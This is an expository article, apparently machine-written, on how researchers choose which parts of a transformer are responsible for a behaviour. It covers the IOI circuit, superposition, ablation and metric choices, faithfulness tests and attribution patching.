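# Subset selection and sparsity methods for finding the parts of a neural network responsible for its behaviour

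## The problem of selecting the parts responsible for a behaviour

Subset selection is the task of choosing a few items out of many so that the few do nearly as well as the whole. In statistics the items are usually variables. For example, an analyst may have several hundred candidate predictors of blood pressure and want a formula that uses ten. Such a choice is possible because of sparsity, which means that most entries in some list are zero or could be set to zero with little effect on the result. Researchers face the same task when they ask which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and they have borrowed many of the statisticians' methods.

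Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Developers design the training process, but the steps emerge from training, so nobody has a list of the network's parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Researchers also have to decide which parts matter for any given behaviour.

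### A transformer as a graph

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each later layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

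The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream at one token to the stream at another. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it reads from, and others determine what it reads there and writes at the destination. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It passes the token's vector through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

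Because the stream is a sum, the input to any head or MLP layer has one term for the original token vector and one for the output of each earlier component. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer reads the earlier one's output, however many layers lie between them. A transformer is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every component that can read its output. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the present input. This changes its term for every later component that reads it, whereas cutting an edge changes the term for only one.

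GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the early experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 156 components. Heads in the same layer cannot feed one another, which leaves 11,298 possible edges between components. This count leaves out the token vectors and the final output, and it treats each head's three separate inputs as one. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out, so a search over connections between single neurons would be vastly larger. Even the 144 heads alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, too many to test one by one.

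### The indirect object identification task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

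Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit here means a subset of the graph that they claim carries out the task. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John" so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

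IOI is still used for practical reasons, several of which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists. The answer is one token, so scoring is easy. The experimenter can vary names, places and sentence patterns independently, and there is a published circuit to compare with. Accuracy on that paper's prompts was 79.7%, so there are also failures to study.

### Why neurons make awkward units

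Attention heads are large parts, so an explanation in terms of neurons would be finer-grained. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, and conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers.

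The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature, or property of its input, as a direction in the space of activations. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that fit grows exponentially in $n$ if they need only be almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

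"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

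A network can store five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, only if features that are not neighbours are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the other two. A unit that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, and a small threshold removes the 0.31, so the network recovers the right answer. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points exactly along the direction between them. The reading there is 0.62, but only 0.19 along the direction of each active feature, so the output would include a feature that is absent.

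Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating" much larger and sparser networks, though they say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models. If so, the sensible units are features, and a neuron is an arbitrary mixture of several of them. This idea motivates interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In work on SAEs, "feature" means an entry of the dictionary.

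### Two forms of the selection problem

Whatever the units, the selection problem has the same shape. Let $S$ be a set of components and let $f(S)$ be the network's performance on the behaviour when only the components in $S$ are left intact. For IOI, $f(S)$ could be the average logit difference with every head outside $S$ ablated. One form of the problem fixes a budget of $k$ components and asks for the best performance:

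$$\max_{S}\; f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le k.$$

The other fixes a threshold $\tau$ and asks for the smallest set that reaches it:

$$\min_{S}\; |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(S) \ge \tau.$$

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use the budget form, with sets of exactly $K$ components. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) also uses the budget form and chooses edges with an integer programming solver. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* uses the threshold form, looking for the smallest subgraph that keeps performance within a tolerance. Solving the budget form for every $k$ would also solve the threshold form, because the solution for the first $k$ at which the score passes $\tau$ is the smallest set that meets the threshold.

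A toy network with four components, A, B, C and D, illustrates the difficulties. Let $f(S)$ be 6 if A or B is in $S$, plus 4 if both C and D are in $S$. A and B are redundant, while C and D contribute only together. The full network scores 10. With a budget of one component, the best score is 6, from A or B, and adding any second component leaves it at 6. With three components, the best score is 10, reached by both {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. These are the smallest sets that match the full network's score, and $f$ provides no basis for choosing between them.

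Unlike the toy, real networks can have components that hurt performance on the task. Wang and colleagues found heads that push the output away from the right name, so ablating them raises the logit difference. A subset can therefore outscore the full network. That may be welcome if the goal is a small network that is good at IOI, but anyone trying to explain GPT-2 small should reward closeness to the full network's outputs instead of a high score.

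### Inputs, training samples and components

The set $S$ in the two formulas could also hold words of the prompt or training examples instead of parts of a network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that three research communities have been working on the same problem under different names. Each wants a function that scores items by their influence on an output, and the communities differ mainly in what the items are.

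| Items in $S$ | Meaning of $f(S)$ | Cost of one evaluation | Simplest removal experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables, such as words or pixels | Performance when the network sees only the inputs in $S$ | A run of the network | Cover one patch of an image with grey |
| Training samples | Performance of a network trained on $S$ alone | A complete training run | Leave out one sample and retrain |
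| Components | Performance when everything outside $S$ is ablated | A run of the network | Replace one component's output |

All three communities also use similar methods. They remove items and observe the output, use gradients to estimate the effect of removal, or fit a linear model that predicts the output from which items are present. Researchers have applied the Shapley value to inputs, samples and neurons. This rule from game theory averages an item's contribution over all the subsets it could join.

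Zhang and colleagues also express reservations. The communities have different aims, and their methods compete with different alternatives: network pruning for components and dataset compression for samples. Methods for components depend on the architecture, whereas some methods for inputs can treat the network as a black box. Several important techniques, including sparse autoencoders, do not fit the shared scheme. In all the communities, results change with the random seed, and a ranking that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

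Selection also differs from attribution in that it must return a set, whereas attribution gives every item a score. The scores determine the set only if the items' contributions are additive. In the four-component example they are not, because the value of A depends on whether B is present.

### What a good set should satisfy

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, and most later work uses some version of them. Here $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is the average logit difference.

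A circuit is behaviourally faithful if it alone gives nearly the same outputs as the full network on the chosen inputs. Wang and colleagues measured the gap as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F$ is average performance, $M$ is the full network and $C$ is the circuit. For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, compared with a full-network score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. This test is lenient because a circuit could match the network's average while making errors on different sentences. Geng and colleagues instead compare the two output distributions on each prompt.

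A circuit is complete if nothing outside it can still perform the behaviour once the circuit is removed. The formal test is stricter and requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, so that the circuit and the full network $M$ behave alike when $K is removed from both. This test exists because Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found that ablating all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as other heads that do not normally do this job took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, and so scored very well on faithfulness, but its logit difference was far below the network's when the experimenters removed the same parts from both. Even the 26-head circuit failed the test when a deliberate search for bad cases found sets $K$ with gaps as large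 as 3.09.

Minimality means that no component can leave the circuit without loss. {A, C, D} is minimal: without A it scores 4, and without C or D it scores 6. But it is incomplete, because B, left on its own, still scores 6. The set of all four is complete and not minimal, since A can go while B stays. No full-scoring set in this example passes both tests. Wang and colleagues avoid the clash with a gentler rule, under which a component $v$ earns its place if there is some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter:

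$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

With B removed, removing A lowers the score by 6, so A counts as necessary and the four-component set passes. But the threshold form of the selection problem would never return that set, because a smaller one scores just as well. When a network has exact backups, a perfect solution to the selection problem is therefore always incomplete.

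Checking components one at a time does not establish that a circuit is minimal in the fullest sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a circuit can break when any single component is removed but remain faithful when two are removed together. This can happen when one component adds an error and the other cancels it.

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the circuit, or whatever replaces the network, to compute the outputs by the same steps as the full network. Behavioural faithfulness does not imply it, because different procedures can give the same results, as sorting algorithms do. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using one unit if the number is positive and another if it is negative. Olah trained a transcoder, a substitute that learns to predict a layer's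 output from its input with few units active, and it found exactly those units. He then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that recognises this list and outputs the whole answer, which no unit in the original network does. The memorised answer is correct and takes one active unit instead of three, so the pressure towards sparsity favours the wrong mechanism. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but the example is enough to show that this failure can occur.

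The backup heads suggest that selection also has this problem, even though a selected circuit consists of the network's own parts with their own weights. GPT-2 small without its name mover heads keeps about 95% of the logit difference, although it lacks the heads that do the copying in the intact network. Ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain, and they may then behave in ways they normally do not. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and they add that a circuit can score well on an ablation-based measure because it happens to suit the altered conditions. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* concludes that researchers should not judge circuits by size and task performance alone, but these are the only two quantities in either form of the selection problem.

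### Three claims under the name of sparsity

People who say that networks are sparse may mean that few components are needed for a task, that few features are active on any one input, or that few weights are nonzero. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the expected case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total. This does not imply that the weights are sparse. In the pentagon network, two weights set the direction of each of the five features, and at least nine of those ten weights are non-zero however the pentagon is rotated. It also does not imply that a task needs few components, because the few features active on one sentence may differ from those active on the next, and the total over a varied set of prompts could be large.

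The reported size of a circuit depends on how its components are counted. The IOI circuit contains 26 of 144 attention heads, or 18%, but Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position. They also left every MLP layer in place. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the count omits much of what the behaviour needs.

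Most methods for finding circuits assume that a sparse part of the network carries out the behaviour, and there is some support for this. In GPT-2 small, only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the choice of name, and a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium also found a sparse set. The architecture allows this because each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the stream without affecting each other's information. If networks do simulate larger sparse networks, a narrow task should use a small part of the simulated network, though that part could still be spread over many of the real network's neurons.

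The assumption may still fail for a new task, and an algorithm will return a set whether or not it holds. Suppose all 144 heads contributed equally to the IOI behaviour. The threshold form, set at 87% of full performance, would return 126 heads. The budget form with $k = 26$ would return an arbitrary 26 heads, with a score of 18%.

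## Choosing the units, the ablation and the measure

Before searching for a good set $S$, researchers have to decide how to measure $f(S)$. They choose which parts of the network can be kept or removed, what value replaces each removed part, and how to score the network's output. Reasonable researchers differ on all three choices, so the same circuit in the same network can score well under one version of $f$ and badly under another.

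### Units

| Unit | Candidates in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Whole attention and MLP layers | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 |
| Edges between heads, MLP layers, token vectors and output | 32,491 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| Learned features | Depends on the dictionary, often tens of thousands per layer |
| Weights, leaving out the token matrices | About 85 million |

The edge count comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). It is larger than the 11,298 edges between components because it includes the token vectors and the final output, and counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key determine where the head reads, and the value determines what it reads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads. That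 total fits a count with one input per head. Such conventions affect how small a circuit looks, since 1,000 edges would be 8.7% of that graph and 3.1% of the larger one.

Heads are the easiest units to search and to describe. Testing each one alone takes 144 ablations, and a reader can keep track of a circuit of 26 heads. But keeping a head means keeping everything it does, including what it does for other tasks. Edges are more selective, since a circuit can keep a head's contribution to the output and cut its contribution to some later head. However, there are 32,491 edges to search, and the resulting diagram may have a thousand arrows.

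Neurons are a finer unit than MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a circuit that includes the layer may need only some of them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports an IOI circuit that omits half of the MLP layers and 73.6% of all MLP neurons, with an accuracy of 95.8%. In the layers it keeps, the circuit therefore omits nearly half of the neurons. The method selects nodes rather than edges because GPT-2 small has more than 600 million possible edges between neurons in different layers.

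Weights are the finest units, but a small share of them can still involve most of the network's nodes and edges. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, tested a weight-pruning method whose IOI subnetwork kept 1.87% of the weights, 93.6% of the nodes and every edge. A node drops out only when all of its weights are zero, and an unstructured search does nothing to concentrate the zeros in particular nodes. Learned features may be easier to interpret than neurons or weights, but they replace the network's activations with an approximation that has its own errors.

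### What to put in place of a removed part

Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest ablation. It needs no other prompts and removes everything the component outputs. But later layers may rely on output that is the same for every prompt. Suppose component U outputs 3 on every IOI prompt, while component V outputs 1 if the answer is the first name and −1 if it is the second. A later unit outputs max(0, U + V − 2), which is 2 for the first name and 0 for the second. If U is set to zero, the unit outputs 0 in both cases, so the distinction is lost even though U carried no information about the answer.

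Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they have in common. U's average is 3, so ablating U does no harm. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same pattern and three unrelated names, separately for each token position. The averages therefore preserve the sentence pattern and the information that a name should come next, but not which names occurred. An average can also be a value that the component never produces. For example, if both answers are equally common, V's average is 0, and replacing V's output with 0 makes the later unit output 1, which it never does on a real prompt.

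The third common method takes the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, a version of the same sentence with some crucial word changed. Hanna and colleagues define it for edges. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $i_{uv}$ a gate that is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. The input to $v$ is then

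$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

This is a normal run when every gate is open and a run on the counterfactual prompt when every gate is closed. Otherwise, a component may receive a mixture of the two that no single prompt would produce.

The circuit has access to any information the two prompts share, even if the components that compute it are left out. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. In a transformer of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs have identical activations at every token before the change. A component that contributes only at those tokens can therefore be left out without affecting the score. If the counterfactual sentence has different names from the beginning, that component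 has to be in the circuit.

### Circuits that must work alone

A circuit that leaves out U passes under mean ablation and replacement, but fails under zero ablation. Whether this counts against it depends on what the circuit is for. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that circuits are rarely worth finding if they cannot operate by themselves, and introduces the term "sheaf" for a set of edges and weights that still performs the task when everything else is set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A circuit has a causal role inside the full model, while a sheaf must also be sufficient in isolation. The paper selects only edges, and one of its IOI sheaves has 100% accuracy with 1,158 edges (3.56% of the total).

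The difference can be large. Yu and colleagues used zero ablation to test circuits from ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time if replacing their activations makes little difference. On IOI, ACDC's circuit gave the right name 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sheaf from their method, DiscoGP, scored 100% with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights. On questions about facts, ACDC's circuit scored 1.0% and DiscoGP's sheaf 93.1%. The gap was much smaller on a task in which a pronoun must match the gender of a name, where ACDC's circuit scored 83.3% and DiscoGP's sheaf 98.5%.

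The test used zero ablation, and DiscoGP also learns its selection under zero ablation. ACDC looks for edges that matter when the rest of the network supplies plausible activations, so it can drop anything like U. These numbers are therefore not evidence that ACDC failed at the task it was designed for.

Yu and colleagues reply that replacement is too lenient a test. On IOI they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the normal activation on an edge and its counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. They take this as a sign that supposedly removed edges may still carry a lot of information about the task. The measurement supports this only weakly, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 still differ by about 9% of their length, and this difference could hold everything about which name occurred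 twice. Most of what the vectors have in common could encode grammar and position, which the two sentences share by design.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* warns that zero or mean ablation distorts the context, which may lead a search to a new solution instead of the one the network uses. It compares this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains subnetworks that do well on a task without training. A search over 85 million weights is large enough that it could find a new solution of this kind. So a sheaf that does well under zero ablation can match the network's behaviour without using the same mechanism.

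### What to measure

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it doesn't measure how likely the two names are together. It is also unbounded, and Yu and colleagues object that a few extreme prompts can dominate its average. They prefer task accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit favours the right answer. Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse, because it counts a slight preference for "Mary" the same as a strong one.

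Cross-entropy on the answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the circuit gives it. It changes smoothly, so it suits methods that learn by gradient descent. DiscoGP uses the full network's prediction as the answer, so the circuit has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. However, cross-entropy keeps improving as the circuit becomes more confident, even beyond the network's own confidence. For tasks with many right answers, Hanna and colleagues use a difference of probabilities. After "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", they add up the probabilities of 42 to 99 and subtract those of 00 to 41.

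KL divergence compares whole distributions. If the full network gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the circuit gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it works for any task without a list of right answers. Here is an invented case in which a circuit keeps the right answer and loses most of the distribution:

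| Next token | Full network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| "John" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "the" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Thousands of others, each very unlikely | about 0 | 0.85 in total |

"Mary" is the most probable token in both columns and six times as likely as "John", so neither the accuracy nor the logit difference (log 6, or 1.79) changes between them. Cross-entropy on "Mary" rises from 0.51 to 2.12. The KL divergence is 0.7 × log 5 + 0.3 × log 30, or about 2.15, which is large. But if we count only the two names and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, the divergence is zero.

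Published results show the same pattern. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports an accuracy of 93.1% and a KL divergence of 6.69 for DiscoGP's IOI circuit, compared with 95.2% and 0.17 for Edge Pruning's. Yu and colleagues report a divergence of only 0.02 for DiscoGP on IOI, but they calculate it over the possible answers, not the whole vocabulary. This choice of tokens could explain much of the gap between the two DiscoGP divergences, though the papers may differ in other ways.

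Yu and colleagues think that KL over the full vocabulary unfairly penalises a circuit for lacking abilities unrelated to the task. That seems right if the claim is only about how the network chooses between two names. But an explanation of how GPT-2 small continues the sentence also has to account for the probability of "the" and the very low probabilities of the other 50,000 tokens.

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers usually convert them to a share of the full network's performance. A plain ratio is misleading if the ablated network has a score of its own. After "The nurse said that", a biased model prefers "she", and if the counterfactual replaces "nurse" with "man", it prefers "he". Suppose the logit difference is 2 in the normal run and −2 with everything replaced. A circuit that scores 0 has recovered none of the performance as a plain ratio, but it has moved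 the output half of the way. Both Hanna and colleagues and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore subtract the fully ablated score:

$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = \frac{f(S) - f(\emptyset)}{f(\text{all}) - f(\emptyset)}.$$

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common ways to summarise faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so values above 1 raise the score. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it counts those values as errors.

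### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect the measured faithfulness of a published circuit. They specify an ablation by six settings: its units; whether it acts on nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; the direction; and the set of components it acts on. The direction is either destroying the signal in a normal run or restoring it in a counterfactual one. Restoring is a less strict test, because the normal output of a late head already depends on earlier components outside the circuit. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these settings.

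Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of nodes, with different heads kept at different token positions. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, even though the edge version is closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. With the original method, the score rose when each average was taken over more prompts, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

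The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full network's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%, because the second prompt's ratio is 1,000%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit did not match the network on many prompts even when the average was good. Two other published circuits gave similar results.

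The correct circuit can depend on the ablation, even when the program a network runs is known. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the program uses from one of this network's edges is the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so replacement preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when they evaluated three algorithms that use replacement, and all three seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues treated the replacement circuit as correct instead, and had all three algorithms select edges, each recovered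 it perfectly.

The best circuit depends on the choice of ablation as well as on the network and the prompts. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the network predict a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the network predicts.

Later work supports the general finding. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, on a task in which the model repeats a token from earlier in a random sequence. They tested each circuit first by keeping only the selected edges, then by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second, node-based test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite on the IOI circuit, where the node-based test gave the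 lower score. The two results are compatible because the tasks, models and measures all differ, but they mean that no standard correction can convert a node score into an edge score.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, gives an example of adequate reporting. Its default is the logit difference with 256 prompts for the search and 256 for evaluation, a stated sparsity level and a stated random seed. It also reports negative faithfulness scores as they are instead of rounding them up to zero. To make $f(S)$ reproducible, a report should state:

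- the exact model, the units, the total number of candidates, and any parts that are always kept
- whether a head's query, key and value inputs are separate
- whether the ablation acts on nodes or edges, and at which token positions
- the replacement value, with the reference prompts behind any average or the rule for making counterfactuals
- whether the ablation destroys or restores the signal, and whether it acts on the circuit or on everything outside it
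- the output measure, the tokens it covers, and whether the target is the correct answer or the network's own
- the baseline, the order of averaging and division, any clipping of scores, and the spread across prompts
- the prompts for search and for evaluation, the random seeds and the numerical precision

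## Scoring each component alone and keeping the highest scores

The way to choose a set that takes the least compute is to score each component separately, sort the scores and keep the top $k$. This procedure never tests components as a set. If each component adds a fixed amount to $f$ regardless of which others are intact, the top $k$ are still the best set of that size. Most of the research has focused on estimating the scores with little compute and then reducing the errors in those estimates. But even exact scores can produce a bad set when components can substitute for each other or work only together.

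### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one component's output with its value on a counterfactual prompt and measures how much the network's output changes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models from the statistics of indirect effects. In the paper's medical example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health, so part of the drug's effect is indirect, through the aspirin.

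Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the intermediate variables through which a change in the input affects the output. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron's output to its value on the "man" prompt. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect.

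In general, let $L$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and write it as a function of one component's output. If that output is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual one, the component's effect is

$$\Delta = L(a') - L(a).$$

Researchers usually sort components by the absolute value of $\Delta$, averaged over many prompts, so the circuit can also include components that work against the right answer.

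Measuring each component's effect takes one run of the network per prompt. This is feasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but measuring its 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts would take 32 million runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

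### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. It assumes that $L$ is roughly a straight line between $a$ and $a'$. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a L(a),$$

so the estimated effect is the change in the component's output multiplied by the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a L(a).$$

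Scoring every component in the network takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the original prompt gives each component's $a$, and the one on the counterfactual prompt gives each $a'$. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for every component in the one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the score in one line of code.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and named it edge attribution patching (EAP). Because a component's input is a sum, a small change to any one term changes the whole by the same amount. Every edge into a component $v$ therefore has the same gradient, namely the gradient at $v$'s input. With $z_u$ and $z'_u$ as the two outputs of $u$, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

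$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

One backward pass gives $\nabla_v L$ for every $v$, and the 32,491 edge scores need only a multiplication each.

Syed and colleagues treated the published circuits for three tasks as correct and measured how well each method recovered their edges. EAP beat ACDC, which tests edges by actually patching them, on two of the three. But EAP's estimates of the patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large.

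Recovering a published circuit is also a weak test of whether a selection works. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit can have nearly all the right heads and still lack an edge they depend on.

### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a component outputs −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the counterfactual one, and that $L$ is GELU, the non-linear function in GPT-2's neurons, applied to this output. GELU is almost flat for negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Replacing the original output with the counterfactual one raises $L$ by 3.15. The slope of GELU at −1 is −0.083, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 4 × −0.083 = −0.33, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

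The softmax in attention heads causes the same problem. Softmax turns a head's scores for the tokens into weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and the first one's score is higher by 6, its weight is 0.998. Replacing the query so that the scores are equal lowers the weight to 0.5, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.015. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that had large effects but that the gradient estimate ranked low. They fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less computation than two more forward passes.

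Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure caused by cancellation. Suppose a head changes the output by 10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, and the method misses an important head. To break up the cancellation, they recalculate the gradients once for each layer with that layer's contribution blocked, then average the absolute scores. This requires one more backward pass per layer.

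With some output measures, every score is zero. For example, the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full network's is never negative, and it is zero in the original run, where nothing has been changed. The divergence is therefore at its minimum there, so all its gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. Correcting only for the curve of the neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse than no correction. They use the next term of the Taylor expansion instead:

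$$\Delta \approx \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ through the whole network. In the GELU example, this raises the estimate from −0.33 to 1.60. The correction needs an additional backward pass for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it only where the second term is large compared with the first.

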